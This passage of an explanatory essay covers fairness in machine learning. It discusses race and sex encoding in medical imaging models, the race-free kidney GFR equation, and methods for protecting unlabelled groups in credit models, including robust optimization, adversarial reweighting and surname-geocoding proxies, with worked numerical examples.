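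Other research supports reducing shortcuts without requiring invariance. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and the classifiers fairer. Newer models trained on both images and text appear to have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that one such model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could extract, and that it missed disease in female and Black patients more often than the radiologists' biases would explain.

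Some of the encoded information may come from how hospitals take the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect networks' predictions of race, and that correcting for such differences reduced underdiagnosis bias. Suppose one group's X-rays are more often taken with a portable scanner, and a network gives systematically lower risks to portable images. With one threshold for all images, the network will miss more disease in that group even if it doesn't use race. A separate threshold for portable images would help, and setting it requires knowing which scanner was used but not the patient's race.

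Scanner settings can't fully explain how the networks recognise race, because Gichoya and colleagues found that the ability persisted when they trained networks on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. But removing information about scanner settings is much easier to justify than removing information about race, because hardly anyone would argue that a scanner setting should affect the diagnosis.

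### What would this patient's X-ray look like if she were a man?

People who worry that a model encodes race or sex often want two patients with the same lungs to get the same diagnosis. The example of severe and mild disease shows that an invariant representation doesn't ensure this. Counterfactual invariance seems closer to what they want because it concerns individual patients, but someone first has to decide what a patient's X-ray would show if their race or sex were different.

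Sex influences chest shape, tissue distribution, organ size and how some diseases appear, so it is hard to define the male counterpart of a woman with an enlarged heart. If he has the same heart in a larger chest, it may no longer count as enlarged, and the diagnosis should then change. If his heart is scaled up with his chest, someone has to decide by how much. And if sex also affects how heart disease develops, it isn't obvious whether he should have the disease at the same stage.

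One answer is to change everything that sex affects, so that the new image looks like that of a typical man with the same label. Petersen and colleagues point out that invariance to this change again leads to equal risk distributions among people with the same label, which brings back the problems with calibration and severity. The other answer is to change only some of the effects, such as breast tissue, and hold the rest fixed. This requires a diagram of the causes behind the image and usually data on every variable in it. A mistake in the diagram undermines the guarantee. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no application of this approach to medical images.

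For race, it is unclear what changing the attribute would mean. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. Changing a patient's race could mean giving them different ancestors, or a different life with different housing, work and medical care. It could also mean changing only the entry in the hospital's records. That would leave the X-ray unchanged, so any network that receives only the image would pass the test, even one that recognises race almost perfectly and uses it.

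Petersen and colleagues suggest that encoding such information may sometimes help. A network that builds its own representation could pick out the physical differences that matter for a disease and treat them as matters of degree, without sorting people into a few official categories. That might serve mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than a rule with a separate category for each group. They admit that this picture is idealised, and only tests can show whether a particular network works this way.

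### The race term in the kidney equation

For years, doctors took race into account when estimating how well a patient's kidneys were working. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product from muscle, out of the blood. Laboratories convert the creatinine level into an estimate of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. A widely used equation from 2009 also included age, sex and race. It multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine levels, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR.

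Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, fitted a replacement equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. They tested the equations on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, of whom 14.3% were Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
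|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term and changing nothing else would have left Black patients with the largest error in the table. Fitting a new equation spread the error over both groups. For Black patients, the typical error stayed about the same size but changed direction. For everyone else it grew from 0.5 to 3.9. The difference between the groups' median errors rose from 3.2 to 7.5, so by that measure the equation without race is the less equal one. (With either equation, at least 85% of the estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value.)

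Because treatment depends on GFR thresholds, an estimate that is too high can delay care. In the United States, adults can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's estimate before the race multiplier had to fall to about 17.3 to reach that point, so Black patients could start accumulating time later than others with the same age, sex and creatinine level. An overestimate can also delay a diagnosis of kidney disease or a referral to a specialist.

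In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had disadvantaged. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 people had received waiting-time credit, averaging about two years.

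Lower estimates can also do harm. Doctors reduce or withhold some medicines when kidney function seems poor, and a low estimate can disqualify someone from donating a kidney. For patients who aren't Black, the new equation's higher estimates may delay a diagnosis. Whether the change was an improvement therefore depends on how one weighs a late referral against an unnecessarily low dose, which can't be determined from the size of the gap. Because a place in the transplant queue is so valuable, the case for the change is strong even though the gap grew.

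The conflict eased when Inker and colleagues combined creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates kidney function but depends less on muscle than creatinine does. With both measurements, their equation without race was more accurate, and the difference between the groups was smaller. They could establish this only because the studies had recorded each participant's race.

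## Lending without records of race or sex: protecting groups that cannot be observed

A company that offers car loans or credit cards in the United States usually has no record of applicants' race, because federal rules generally forbid it to ask. Its credit model, which estimates from an application whether someone will repay, may still be less accurate for some groups than for others.

### What lenders may record

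The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are:

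- Home loans, where lenders have to ask about race, ethnicity and sex.
- Small-business loans, where many lenders will have to collect such data about the owners. The CFPB has given them until January 1, 2028 to comply.
- Self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance. It must tell applicants that they don't have to answer.

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, so a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group without a legitimate business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, concluded that ECOA does not authorise such claims, arguing that the law's text has no language about effects. Earlier regulators had relied on the legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that allowed courts and agencies to consider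 effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA authorises disparate-impact claims.

The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, August 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a lawsuit against the new rule (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

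Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out. At the federal level, this liability therefore applies mainly to home loans, where lenders have group labels. For car loans and credit cards, lenders usually don't have these labels, and they no longer face disparate-impact claims under ECOA unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of that law.

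In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*). Sex is not in this specially protected category. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. These developers may process specially protected data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do, but they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

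### A model that never receives the attribute

Withholding race and sex from a credit model doesn't make it invariant to them. Suppose a model that never receives anyone's race approves every applicant in one district and none in another. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants live in the first district, and the rest live in the second, the approval rates are 80% for white applicants and 20% for Black applicants.

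Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tested how well a simple linear model could predict people's sex from the rest of their records. The model was 84% accurate on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone has a high income, whereas always guessing "man" would be right about two thirds of the time. One column gives each person's role in the family, with values such as "husband" and "wife".

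Ignoring the group can also make a model less accurate for that group. A short credit history may indicate risk for most people, but for a recent immigrant it may mean only that they haven't been in the country long. Standard training fits the more common pattern, so the model may underrate reliable immigrants.

### Protecting every group above a minimum size

The robust optimization method by Hashimoto and colleagues needs no group labels, but the lender has to assume a minimum share of applicants, α, for any group it wants to protect. This share sets the radius r = (1/α − 1)², which limits how far the weights on the training data can move from their original values. Training then alternates between finding the reweighting within this limit that gives the highest average loss and adjusting the model to reduce that loss.

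In practice there is a shortcut. For a threshold η, the lender minimizes the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

With η = 1, losses of 0.5, 1.2 and 3 contribute 0, 0.04 and 4. Applicants whose losses are already low therefore contribute nothing, and the highest losses dominate. The lender then searches for the best value of η.

The guarantee holds because each group is itself a reweighting of the data. To get the average loss of a group with 20% of the applicants, give each member a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0. The chi-squared distance of this reweighting from the original data is

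0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4

The radius for α = 20% is 16, which is larger than it needs to be. A group with share α is never further away than 1/α − 1, so a radius of 1/α − 1, or 4 in this case, would be enough.

| Smallest share | Hashimoto and colleagues' radius | Smallest part of the data that can receive all the weight | Sufficient radius | Smallest part with that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
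| 20% | 16 | 5.9% | 4 | 20% |
| 5% | 361 | 0.28% | 19 | 5% |

A lender with 100,000 applicants that wanted to protect groups of 5,000 would thus allow reweightings that put all the weight on only 276 people. Those people may have nothing in common except that the model does badly on them.

The resulting guarantee can be empty. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of applicants and the smallest group makes up 20%. With a radius of 16, a reweighting can place all the weight on the misclassified applicants, so the upper limit on a group's error rate is 100%. Simple arithmetic gives a better one. Even if every mistake fell in the smallest group, its error rate would be 10/20, or 50%. (In training, the method uses a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, so it can still improve the model.)

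Hashimoto and colleagues explain that their limit is close to the true worst-group loss when people in the same group have similar losses. It is loose when a group does well on average but a few of its members have very high losses. The method may then focus on those people instead of the worst-served group.

Their experiments concern services that people can stop using. In a simulation, users who received wrong predictions were more likely to leave, and the developer retrained the model on those who remained. With standard training, the smaller group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs, while robust optimization kept it at about 80%. They also asked people to retype tweets using word-completion software. For tweets in African-American English, robust optimization raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people who would keep using the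 software from 70% to 85%.

A similar cycle could arise in lending, because a lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. But Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loan decisions. The people for whom the model's loss is highest may not belong to the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti and colleagues try to avoid protecting arbitrary collections of people. They consider only reweightings that a second, fairly simple model can produce from an applicant's features and label. The two models train in turn on the same weighted loss, which the credit model h minimizes and the second model f, called the adversary, maximizes:

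min over h of max over f of Σ λ(x, y) × ℓ(h(x), y)

The adversary gives each example a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1, which determines its weight:

λ(x, y) = 1 + f(x, y) / (average of f over all examples)

Suppose a quarter of the people in the data have short credit histories but do repay, and the credit model often rejects them. If the adversary outputs 0.9 for each of them and 0.1 for everyone else, its average output is 0.3. Their weight is then 1 + 0.9/0.3 = 4, while everyone else's is about 1.3. Errors on these applicants now count more in the credit model's loss, so training does more to correct them. As their losses fall, the adversary can raise the total weighted loss more by shifting weight to other applicants.

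The experiments used a linear adversary, which could give more weight to people with short histories, for example, but could not easily single out a few unrelated applicants. A more flexible adversary could find smaller groups, but it could also fit the oddities of individual applicants.

Adversarially reweighted learning assumes that features and labels show roughly where the disadvantaged group is in the data. It relies on the same kind of indirect information that lets a model infer a person's sex from other columns. Lahoti and colleagues accept that they can guarantee nothing for a group that cannot be identified from the data.

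Their evidence for the assumption is mixed. They report that a linear model predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult, 94% on law-school data and 61% on COMPAS, and sex with 84%, 58% and 78% respectively. But most people in the first two datasets are white, so high accuracy for race is easy to achieve there. About four fifths of the defendants in COMPAS are men, so 78% for sex is no better than guessing that every defendant is a man. The model clearly succeeded only in predicting sex on Adult.

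The next table gives the AUC in the group where it was lowest. For robust optimization, it uses the better of the two versions tested. The last column shows results for a method that uses everyone's group membership to give more weight to rare combinations of group and label.

| Dataset | Standard training | Robust optimization | Adversarial reweighting | Reweighting with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
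| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.678 |

Adversarial reweighting produced small gains for the worst group, but on COMPAS it did slightly worse than standard training. The largest improvement was for the smallest group on Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. Lahoti and colleagues chose all settings by overall AUC, so the method needed no group labels for validation, unlike Just Train Twice on the Waterbirds photographs.

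AUC hides one problem that matters to lenders. The adversary can use the label, so it can give more weight to everyone with a particular outcome. On Adult, it gave high weights to all the people with high incomes, even those the model already classified correctly. If a credit model gave defaults four times the weight of repayments, a group of similar applicants with a true default risk of 10% would get an estimate of about 31%:

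4 × 0.1 / (4 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The ranking of applicants, and so the AUC, might not change, but a lender that set interest rates from these estimates would overcharge people. The lender could correct the estimates afterwards for applicants as a whole, but without group labels it couldn't check whether the correction worked in each group.

### When high loss has another cause

Both methods treat high loss as a sign that the model is failing someone. But an applicant can have a high loss because a clerk recorded a repaid loan as a default, or because nobody could have predicted the outcome. Giving more weight to a wrong label teaches the model the error. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and left open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. Wang, Yin and colleagues add that the worst-off "group" may consist mainly of misclassified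 people, so improving results for them may do little for any disadvantaged community.

Lahoti and colleagues reply that random errors are scattered across the data, where a simple adversary can't isolate them. They tested this by reversing a growing share of the labels in the Adult data. Adversarial reweighting and robust optimization, which was set to protect groups making up at least 20% of the data, did about equally well until a fifth of the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, robust optimization became much worse, while adversarial reweighting declined less.

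The reply works less well for errors that follow a pattern. For example, if a credit bureau often confuses people who share a common surname, wrong labels will be concentrated among them. An adversary with access to surnames, or to something related to them, could then give those wrong labels extra weight.

Unpredictable outcomes are harder still, because they often follow a pattern. For example, one set of applicants, with short credit histories, might have a true default risk of 50%, and another set a risk of 5%. With the usual logarithmic loss, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average loss of about 0.69 on the first set and 0.20 on the second. The adversary will keep giving more weight to the first set, although no model using the same information could do better on it. More information, such as records of rent payments, might help these applicants. A lender could also try to subtract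 the unavoidable loss before reweighting, but it would need to know each applicant's true risk, which is what the model is supposed to estimate.

### Letting the model choose the groups

A newer approach uses several classifiers. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train one model to divide people into K groups by their features, together with a separate classifier for each group. Write R_k(h) for the error rate of classifier h in group k, h_k for that group's own classifier, and h_0 for a single classifier trained on everyone. They aim for two conditions:

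R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_0) for every group k

R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for all groups k and j

Each group should do at least as well with its own classifier as with the shared one or any other group's. For example, a classifier for people with short credit histories could rely more on income, while another relied on past loans.

Cai and colleagues show mathematically that learned groups can match or outperform groups based on recorded attributes, and report experiments in which learned groups did better. This is plausible because the length of someone's credit history may affect which classifier suits them much more than their race does. Using learned groups also avoids dividing the data into many small combinations of race, sex and age.

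However, the conditions protect the groups that the model learns, which may not match the groups the public cares about. Suppose a learned group contains 900 men and 100 women, and the shared classifier misclassifies 10% of each, or 100 people in total. A new classifier that misclassifies 60 men and 25 women satisfies the first condition because the total falls to 85, even though the error rate for women rises from 10% to 25%.

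To discourage envy between groups, the training objective also rewards each classifier for making mistakes on people assigned to other groups. This does no harm while everyone is in the right group, but it could hurt people assigned to the wrong one. There may also be a legal risk in the United States, where Mondaq advises lenders to watch for proxy discrimination. A learned group that closely tracked race might lead to such a claim.

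### Guessing race from names and addresses

None of these methods tells a lender whether a particular demographic group has benefited. To estimate that, analysts often infer race from an applicant's surname and address, and the CFPB has used this method in its own reviews of lenders. It is called Bayesian improved surname geocoding, and it combines two kinds of census data:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

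As a simple example with only two groups, suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that an area is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 white people. The products are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white people, so the probability that an applicant with this surname and address is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4), or 75%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

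Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that poor proxies can make bias look either smaller or larger than it is. Random errors make bias look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 Black applicants and 80% of 1,000 white applicants, and the proxy assigns a random fifth of each group to the other group. The approval rates for the guessed groups are then 64% and 76%, so a gap of 20 points looks like 12.

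If errors in guessing race are related to income or neighbourhood, approval rates can appear to differ between groups when they are equal. In the next example, the lender approves 70% of each group, and the analyst guesses race from the district alone.

| Applicants approved | Mostly Black district | Mostly white district | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 520 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 700 of 1,000 |
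| White | 100 of 200 | 600 of 800 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Everyone | 620 of 1,000 | 780 of 1,000 | 1,400 of 2,000 |

The analyst would report a gap of 16 points. The proxy misses the Black applicants who live in the mostly white district, and the lender approves 90% of them.

An analyst can avoid assigning each applicant to a single race by counting someone with a 75% probability of being Black as three quarters of a Black applicant and one quarter of a white one. But this method assumes that approval doesn't depend on race among people with the same surname and address. If half of the applicants in an area are Black, and the lender approves 50% of them and 90% of their white neighbours, the method estimates a 70% approval rate for both groups and misses the most direct kind of discrimination.

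### What an incomplete audit can establish

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied how missing labels affect an audit's recommendations. Using American census data, Tomar compared five ways to train a model, hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from them, and recorded which one performed best. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%.

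The repeated audits also used different samples of people, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the training methods and kept them for the evaluation, so the result doesn't show that an auditor can measure disparities without labels. It does show that an auditor should publish how much each figure varies between runs, since even the worst-off combination of race and sex often changed from one run to the next.

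An auditor without group labels for the evaluation can still calculate the range of possible answers. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two districts. In the first district, 95% of applicants are Black, and the lender approves 600 of the 1,000. In the second, 5% are Black, and it approves 800.

In the first district, there are 950 Black applicants and 400 rejections. Even if all 400 rejections went to Black applicants, the lender approved at least 550 of them. It approved at most 600. In the second district, it approved between 0 and 50 of the 50 Black applicants. In total, it approved between 550 and 650 of the 1,000 Black applicants, and therefore between 750 and 850 of the 1,000 white applicants. The approval rate for white applicants is thus 10 to 30 percentage points higher, so the auditor can be sure there is a gap without knowing any applicant's race.

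This works only because the districts are so segregated. If they were 80% and 20% Black, the same calculation would be consistent with anything from a 20-point gap in favour of Black applicants to a 60-point gap against them. The auditor also needs the racial make-up of each district's applicants, which may differ from that of its residents. The calculation covers only approvals, and comparing error rates is harder because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

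A self-test gives actual labels, but some applicants will decline to answer. Suppose 1,000 people apply. The lender approves 240 of the 400 who say they are Black and 320 of the 400 who say they are white, a gap of 20 points. It also approves 140 of the 200 who don't answer. If those 140 are all white and the 60 rejected are all Black, the true gap is 33 points. If the reverse is true, the gap almost disappears, with approval rates of 70.4% for Black applicants and 69.6% for white ones. Chance variation among the 800 who answered adds only about 6 points either way, so the lender would learn more by persuading more people to answer than by testing a larger sample with the same response rate.
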